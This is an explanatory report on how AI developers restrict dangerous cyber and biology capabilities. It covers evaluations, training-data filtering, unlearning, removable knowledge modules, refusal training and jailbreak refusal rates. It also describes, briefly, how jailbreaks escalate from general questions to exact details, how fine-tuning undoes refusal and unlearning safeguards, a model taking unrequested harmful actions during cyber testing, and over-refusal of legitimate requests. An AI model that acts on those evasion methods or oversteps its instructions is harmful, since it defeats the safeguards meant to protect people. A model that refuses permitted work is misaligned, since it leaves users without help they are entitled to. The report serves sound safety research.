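# How AI developers restrict the most dangerous capabilities of their models, and what happens when they do not

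## Dangerous capabilities and the ways a model can be released

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and computer code, and their developers only partly control what the models become good at. A model that gets better at repairing software also gets better at breaking into it, and one that can help a biologist design a gene therapy may also be able to help someone design a virus. Several leading developers now consider some of these abilities too dangerous to offer to the general public. They filter training data, train models to refuse, run automated checks on requests and answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse, or limit the full model to customers whose identity and purpose they have verified. Other developers take few of these measures, or let anyone download the model.

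Whether the measures are worth their drawbacks depends first on whether the models can do dangerous things, and on how much the models add to what a malicious person could do without them.

### Dual use, uplift and thresholds

An ability is dual use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. The standard example is finding flaws in software. An engineer who finds a memory error in a web browser reports it so that the vendor can fix it, while a criminal uses the same error to take over other people's machines. Both search for the error in the same way, so a request for help with the search reveals little about the person asking.

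Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a biological example when it announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Some gene therapies reach a patient's cells inside the shell of a small virus called an adeno-associated virus (AAV). Designers alter the shell and need to predict which altered versions will still assemble. The ability to predict this helps them make better therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

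Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what other available tools and sources already give. A model that recites a textbook gives none, because the textbook is already available. Uplift depends on the user as well as the model, so a professional virologist and a first-year student will get different amounts of uplift from the same answer.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance by the developer, that triggers stronger safeguards. In biology, developers have so far strengthened safeguards without proof of the danger. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so for new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. In cybersecurity, Anthropic made a more definite judgement. It said that its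 Mythos-class models, the tier above its Opus models, had reached a level of significant risk, and in April 2026 it gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software.

### Evidence from simulated networks

The best public evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Its shorter exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

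Real attacks string dozens of such steps together, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

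With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. A second range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of a real gain, because the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the April version could not complete it. AISI also tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above that trend. The upper end of the curve is uncertain because it is based on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

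The Last Ones was an easy target, however. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to their networks.

AISI's next generation of ranges partly answered the objection. One of them, "Zero Energy", simulates a company doing sensitive research, with endpoint protection, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI did not build an attack path into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and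 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three substantial caveats. No security team, human or automated, was responding to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to shield. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

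AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. AISI also did not measure uplift, which strictly means how much a model would help a human attacker. That distinction matters less for attacks of this kind, because AISI gave the models only a goal. A person with no hacking skill who could give the same model the same goal, with the same access and no safeguards, would owe nearly all of any success to the model.

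### Evidence from biology

The evidence is harder to interpret in biology, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Anthropic's main example is a test in which models predicted how a genetic modification would affect the assembly of the AAV shell. The test used unpublished candidates developed by the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. Mythos-class models did better than protein language models, which are specialised for this sort of work, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task.

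That is a striking result for a general-purpose model, but it comes from a developer's test of its own product, on what Anthropic calls the simplest viral trait to predict in this context. The model's output is also only a prediction, and anyone who wanted a virus would still have to make it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied that practical step. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that block harmful requests. The participants had to work out for themselves, without instruction,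 how to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic code.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this direct comparison is nearly uninformative. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that at the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

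The partial results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also monitored 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the control group reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools all the tasks. It estimates a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

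How much of this applies to the models of 2026 is a matter of judgement. The mid-2025 models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. This is probably less of an obstacle now, because the viral-shell result suggests that newer models reason better about such things. The difficulty of learning sterile technique from text may have changed less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because the technique is easier to copy from a video. Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

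The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not turn novices into virologists in 2025. It is weak evidence about novices with a 2026 model and no evidence about trained biologists. The lack of evidence about trained biologists matters because Anthropic said it widened its biology safeguards in June 2026 partly because it was concerned about well-resourced actors, who can hire people with laboratory experience.

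### What a developer can restrict, and against whom

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful use of a capability the system has. A capability restriction removes a capability from the model or withholds it from some users. A classifier that blocks a request for attack code is a safeguard, because the model could still write the code. Leaving virology papers out of the training data is a restriction, and so is giving only verified hospitals and banks access to the full model. An ordinary user who gets no answer may not notice the difference, but an attacker will, because defeating a classifier unlocks the whole capability behind it, while a model that never acquired the capability has nothing to unlock.

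Most of these measures address misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and the model helps. A model can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. AISI described such a case from its own cyber testing, involving the programmers' platform GitHub. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed environment, and the usual cyber classifiers were off. Some safeguards help against both problems. A monitor, for example, can detect an attack in progress whether a person or the model initiated it. Vetting customers, however, does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer.

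### The range of release options

A developer that does not release a model at all can still retrain it, add safeguards, release it later or delete it, unless someone steals the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. But nobody outside the developer benefits from the model, including defenders who could have used it to find flaws in their own systems.

Releasing a model only to vetted users gives up a little of that control. The model still runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can close an account, tighten the terms or switch the model off. But it cannot take back what customers have already obtained, such as a list of unpatched flaws, which remains useful to a thief long after the account is closed. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way, in a programme it calls Project Glasswing.

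A developer that releases a model to the general public behind safeguards has the same controls over far more people, about whom it knows far less. Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example. Anthropic (2026) presents Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model in its system card, the document that sets out a model's tests and risks. The public gets Fable 5, which passes flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A few trusted partners get Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers that flag requests without retraining the model. It repeated the arrangement in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the next versions.

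A developer may also offer a model to everyone with weak safeguards, sometimes because it judges the model less dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average, has no safeguard that blocks cyber requests. The developer can add one later because all traffic passes through servers it controls, but this would not undo any harm done in the meantime.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer can no longer control those copies. The developer can stop distributing the file or publish a safer successor, but people can keep using the old version. Determined users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make models resist harmful modification.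 Open weights also let outside researchers inspect a model, reproduce results and build on it without asking permission, and the public loses those benefits when a developer keeps the weights private.

### From GPT-2 to split releases

The practice of withholding a language model because of possible misuse dates to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam, so at first it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. Larger versions followed in May and August. Also in August, two graduate students published their own replica of the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

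Staged release of this kind only delays open weights. In 2020 OpenAI restricted GPT-3 more durably by keeping the weights and letting approved customers send requests to its servers. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) argued for this as a general approach, in which a developer controls how people use a system instead of handing it over. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with a scale from fully closed to fully open, with hosted and downloadable systems in between.

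In 2019 the danger was largely a forecast, but AISI now measures models that take over simulated networks. A single model can also now sit at several points on Solaiman's scale at once, as Anthropic's does, depending on who is asking and what they are asking about.

Other developers can still reproduce a capability that one developer withholds. AISI found that open-weight models' lag on cyber tasks had shrunk from its 2025 level of 6 to 10 months, though it cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the more recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Help Net Security reports that Haigh puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. On his estimate, withholding a model gives defenders about as much time as the two students took to copy GPT-2.

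## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. After each batch, the training software measures the loss, or how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. A model trained this way on thousands of virology papers will hold a good deal of virology in its weights.

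A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous virology by leaving the relevant papers out of its training data. It can also train the model on those papers and then try to erase what the model learned, or confine that knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete.

### Filtering the training data

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic filtered information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. A classifier, which was a small language model trained on labelled examples, scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They then trained one model from scratch on the remaining text and another on the same amount of unfiltered text, and compared the two.

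The researchers tried six methods of classifying documents, and it was hard to tell in advance which would work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model given written instructions on what to flag, did best in a test on documents that language models had written for the purpose. Running it on the whole collection would have cost too much, so the researchers added it as a second step after the small classifier. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the artificial test documents differed too much from real ones, and they went back to using the small classifier alone.

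Filtering with that classifier lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. This shows that filtering can be selective, but even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone could put the knowledge back.

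O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) on 550 billion tokens each. Their main filter was a list of terms typical of biology papers relevant to bioweapons. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the work, gives the number of terms as about 6,000 in its summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. The strictest version of the filter removed any document containing two or more of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version, used only in a shorter final stage, passed such documents to a classifier that could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

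The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to bioweapons work but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities.

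The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models (training them further on a smaller body of text) for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of material that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. They think that the text would be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would need more expertise. The expense and expertise required would stop most individuals, but probably not a state.

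A filtered model can also still use information given to it in a prompt. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a biology paper along with a question about it, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool can find such abstracts itself, so filtering gives less protection in a product that searches the web than in a model without search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds. They also suggest that a developer could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library only for vetted users.

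Filtering seems to work much better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to talk into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost any text, whereas it learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents. As well as filtering, they tried training models on false biology, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

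Removing whole documents wastes useful text, since a paper with one dangerous paragraph may have fifty harmless ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens reduces the unwanted ability just as much and does less harm to the wanted ones.

OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Filtering matters most for open-weight models because their developers cannot put a classifier between the user and the weights. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention filtering explain precisely what they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works in practice.

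### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is applied to a finished model and costs far less than filtering, which requires the developer to decide what is dangerous before an expensive training run. The developer collects text on the dangerous subject and text on subjects the model should retain, then trains the model further to forget the first and keep the second. A method called MaxEnt trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens when the text is on the forbidden subject, and to predict normally on other text. Another method, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity so that text on the forbidden subject no longer produces the same patterns.

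Both methods reward the model for not using the knowledge, even if the knowledge is still in its weights. A small change that keeps the stored fact from reaching the answer is enough to earn the reward, and a little more training undoes that change. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, likewise notes that many unlearning methods mask knowledge instead of removing it.

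O'Brien and colleagues tested this by taking models that had undergone circuit breaking and fine-tuning them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The safeguard quickly stopped working, and the models answered the biology questions again. The filtered models did not improve when fine-tuned on the same text, so the answers could not have come from the text. Circuit breaking must have left the biology knowledge in the other models' weights.

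Circuit breaking still helps when the attacker can only send prompts. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the relevant abstract, while models that had only been filtered did not. An attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply the abstract defeated every combination of defenses the researchers tried.

### Routing knowledge into removable modules

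Filtering dangerous material out of the training data withholds that knowledge from every user, including vaccine laboratories. A developer would have to train two models to offer one with virology to a laboratory and one without it to the public, and each further variant would add to the cost. Wybitul proposed keeping each dangerous subject in its own small module inside a single model, but he did not test the idea.

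Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built and tested a version of this approach called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM builds on gradient routing, an earlier technique that controls which data can update which weights. The research company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing a large block of artificial neurons that does much of the layer's processing. GRAM keeps this block and the rest of the ordinary network as the "core", and adds a few small groups of extra neurons beside the block in every layer. Each group belongs to one subject, and a subject's groups across all layers form its module. Each layer adds the output of its core block to the outputs of the modules that are switched on.

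During training, every batch of text carries a label for its subject, and the label determines which weights may change. In simplified form, the rule for each set of weights is:

θₖ ← θₖ − η · mₖ · ∇ₖL

Here θₖ stands for the weights in set *k*, which is either the core or one of the modules. L is the loss on the current batch, and ∇ₖL is its gradient, the direction in which changing those weights would increase the loss fastest. The training software moves the weights in the opposite direction, with step size η. The mask mₖ is 1 or 0, and when it is 0, the weights in set *k* do not change.

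For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The mask is 1 for the virology module and 0 for the other modules. For the core, it is 1 with a probability the developer chooses, and otherwise 0. For a batch of general text, the mask is always 1 for the core. The software sometimes also switches on one module at random and updates it, so that the core learns to work both with and without a module.

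In the main experiments, the core learned from each virology batch with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the core as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, which would require a probability of zero. Roland and colleagues let the core learn from some of these batches because freezing it completely makes the model somewhat worse at everything, including general text. Letting the core learn from every batch gives the best model, but virology knowledge then spreads through the core, and deleting the module removes little of it.

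The developer deletes a module by setting its output to zero, which removes whatever the model had stored only there. Each module can be on or off independently of the others, so one training run with four modules produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. The developer can also turn a module down partway. In the tests, the corresponding ability rose smoothly as the module was turned up, while general performance stayed flat.

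### How well the modules work

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. A compute ratio is the fraction of its full training run that an ordinary model needed to predict a given kind of text as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 0.6 on virology papers means that the tested model predicts them only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The ratio for a removed subject does not fall to zero even under perfect filtering, because a model that knows English and general science can predict much of a virology paper without knowing any virology.

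The first experiment used about two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers trained small models of 26 million parameters, with separate modules for four of the topics, including alien encounters. One test story began with a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his house. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

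The table gives average compute ratios for GRAM and three other methods. The last column shows what happened when the researchers tried to restore a removed topic by fine-tuning on 128 short samples of it.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
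| Adapters added after filtering | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is almost indistinguishable from filtering here, while MaxEnt removed less and lost nearly all of it after fine-tuning.

The second experiment used more realistic data. Models with 800 million parameters learned from 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the rare programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. GRAM needed one training run to produce the five versions that the researchers compared, while filtering needed a run for each.

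A simpler method did about as well in this test. It trains a general model on filtered data, then adds a small detachable set of weights, called an adapter, for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together, which usually made the adapters interfere with each other. It also did much better in a test on 400-million-parameter models in which the researchers hid half of the labels. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled virology as general text, so the core learned it, and both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The researchers think that once a module starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. This may be GRAM's most useful property, because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

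In the third experiment, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and with both methods the gap in performance between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. Small models learn mostly general language from any text, so removing a subject affects them little, while large models learn more subject-specific knowledge. The trend is encouraging, but the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each. They also changed a detail of the training procedure for the largest model, which made GRAM's result on the kept subject look better than it should at that size.

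The attack in these tests was weak. Against the realistic models, it used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. The researchers expect an attacker with more data to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtering.

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and says it is not sure it ever will. The largest model in the tests was far smaller than a leading commercial one. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The compute ratio measures only how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts virology papers badly probably also gives worse laboratory advice, but the researchers did not test this.

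### Why hacking may be harder to remove than virology

Filtering and GRAM both depend on the dangerous ability coming from text that someone can identify. This is plausible for many facts about pathogens. The effect of a particular mutation on a particular virus may appear in only a handful of papers, and a model that was not trained on them is unlikely to guess it.

To find a flaw in software, a model has to follow what the program does line by line and notice where this departs from what the programmer intended. It needs the same skill to fix ordinary bugs, and it learns this from ordinary code. A filter strict enough to remove the skill would have to remove much of the code from the training data, leaving the model of little use to programmers. Researchers call such abilities entangled, and Roland et al. and Anthropic both acknowledge that there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

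GRAM's cybersecurity results are inconclusive because the cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the core could learn from 2.4 billion tokens of program code, 60 times as much text. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but it may have done little to reduce the model's ability to find a memory error in a browser.

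Biology may not remain the easier case for filtering. If the Mythos-class models succeeded with viral shells through general scientific reasoning, removing virology papers from the training data would weaken that ability less than it would weaken their recall of facts.

Anthropic has tried to selectively reduce cyber ability in at least one released model, Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", but the quote does not include a result. The Decoder reported both the experiment and a big improvement in coding. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi read the system card as showing that the model was more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but had similar cyber ability. The effort may have held cyber ability down while coding improved, but the two abilities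 do not always rise together, so cyber ability might have stayed level anyway. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the effort could show how much it achieved.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, provides better evidence of entanglement. Anthropic said that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks and that any cyber skill probably came from general improvements. But Quartz (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found software flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, succeeding on 4 challenges compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

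According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it created this gap deliberately by not training the model on offensive tasks. That may be right, but Opus 5 is also a cheaper model than Anthropic's best, and writing a working attack may be harder than finding a flaw. In either case, withholding the training did not stop the model from becoming very good at finding flaws. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also blocks Opus 5 from generating exploits and carrying out penetration tests.

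## Training the model to refuse

Developers cannot yet remove hacking ability from a model without making it a worse programmer, so they also train models to refuse some requests. After pretraining, a model only continues text and has no particular tendency to treat a request for attack code differently from a request for a recipe. Developers have to add that tendency in a later stage of training.

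### How developers train refusals

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's procedure for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI has a written policy for each category of risk, such as privacy or illicit activity, that defines which answers are acceptable. To produce example conversations, the researchers give a model a risky request along with the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it. They save the working and the answer, and a second model discards any example whose answer breaks the policy. They then delete the policy from the request and train the new model to produce the same working and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

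Reinforcement learning comes next. The model answers many more requests, a grader scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, but Bengio and colleagues note that human ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong. OpenAI uses automated graders that apply the written policy.

Developers also use adversarial training, in which they search for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked) and train the model to refuse them. A typical jailbreak presents an attack as coursework or security research, then moves from general questions to exact materials, quantities or code. Bengio and colleagues report that the training has improved but that attackers still routinely find new jailbreaks.

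### Judging the request or judging the answer

OpenAI trained its o3 model to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either comply or refuse. Its decision depended heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 twice for the same electrical calculations for setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance, each time in words a fireworks technician could have used. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

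The same difficulty arises with software. Suppose someone pastes in part of an open-source file server and asks the model to find any security flaws and write a program proving that an attacker could exploit them. The code copies a file name from the network into a fixed space in memory without checking its length, so a name that is too long overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. The person asking may be the volunteer who maintains the server, a tester hired to check a hospital's systems, or a criminal who has noticed that the hospital runs this server. All three can download the code and send exactly the same message. The criminal can also add "I maintain this project", and the model has no way to check.

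When a criminal and a software maintainer make the same request, a model trained only to comply or refuse cannot help the maintainer without also helping the criminal. Complying gives the criminal a working attack, while refusing keeps the maintainer from finding out about the flaw. A stricter policy stops more criminals but also turns away more maintainers.

OpenAI introduced a different approach, called safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The grader scores an answer more on whether it would make harm materially easier than on what the user seems to intend. The model can answer in full, give general help without the dangerous details, or decline with a reason and safer alternatives. For example, it may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not give specific instructions. Intent still counts when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building,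 the model should refuse even general information it would give to others.

During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a reward *r*:

r = h × s

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A serious breach of the policy scores 0 for safety, and a borderline one scores between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The table applies the formula to the file server, with invented scores.

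| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the flaw, fixes it and supplies a working attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains the flaw, fixes it and outlines an attack | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Explains the flaw and fixes it | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a seriously unsafe answer gets a low reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal also gets a low reward, so training pushes the model towards the third answer.

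That answer gives the maintainer a repaired server, but it does not give the hospital's tester the proof that the hospital is paying for. The criminal gets no attack program but learns where the flaw is, and may be able to write the attack or have another model write it. Safe completion therefore works best when the danger is in the details, as in a laboratory procedure. With software, the location of an unpatched flaw may be a large part of what an attacker needs, and a model cannot hide it from the criminal without also hiding it from the maintainer.

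### Evidence for safe completion

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, a more realistic but less controlled test because the two models differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the answers.

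GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe completion also made answers to dual-use requests safer, but made little difference to the safety of answers to malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, a modest gain because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and general safety advice 2.

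The researchers also asked human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, to judge answers to 2,000 of the prompts. In the controlled comparison, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, a small gain over the refusal model's 87%. The gain in helpfulness was clear. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time, with ties making up the rest.

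Safe completion may do more to limit the damage when the model makes a mistake. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Again, the gap may also reflect other differences between the two models. These tests provide little evidence about determined attackers, since the prompts came from ordinary users.

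### Astra's refusal figures

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers wrote a fixed set of prompts intended to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. OpenAI then tried the prompts on each model with its production safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. The 95% confidence interval is 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

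OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it says that the older models' results do not represent their performance on real traffic. The comparison favours Astra, because the attackers had aimed their prompts at its predecessors and OpenAI had used some of the attackers to generate training data. To test whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training. The 91.5% is the average across both halves. Even if Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, it must have refused about 83% of the others, so the improvement does seem to extend to unfamiliar attacks.

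The gain in biology was much larger. Astra refused 97.3% of jailbreak prompts in the high-risk biology category, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%.

Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on cyber requests taken from real chats (0.970 compared with 0.983, where 1 means every answer was safe and allowed). OpenAI's new training seems to have made the model much harder to trick without making it safer in ordinary conversation, where it was already doing well.

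A refusal rate of 91.5% also gives attackers a chance to succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the 8.5% is an average over many different prompts. OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which attackers adapted to the model's replies over several turns and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. It reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

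A model can also score well on jailbreak tests by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts, while the stronger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. In biology, Astra refused 2.2% of harmless test requests, twice the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, however, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests.

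### Different boundaries for different accounts

A developer cannot tell from the text of a request who sent it, but it may know something about the account. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it judges to be higher risk. Under the stricter boundary, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests that it would normally allow. In the file-server example, it might refuse even to look for the flaw. OpenAI trained a similar boundary for biology.

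This makes refusals stricter for suspicious accounts without making them stricter for everyone, but it depends on OpenAI identifying the right accounts. A criminal who opens a new account has no suspicious history, and so gets the standard boundary. Security researchers may get the strict one if their legitimate work looks like an attack.

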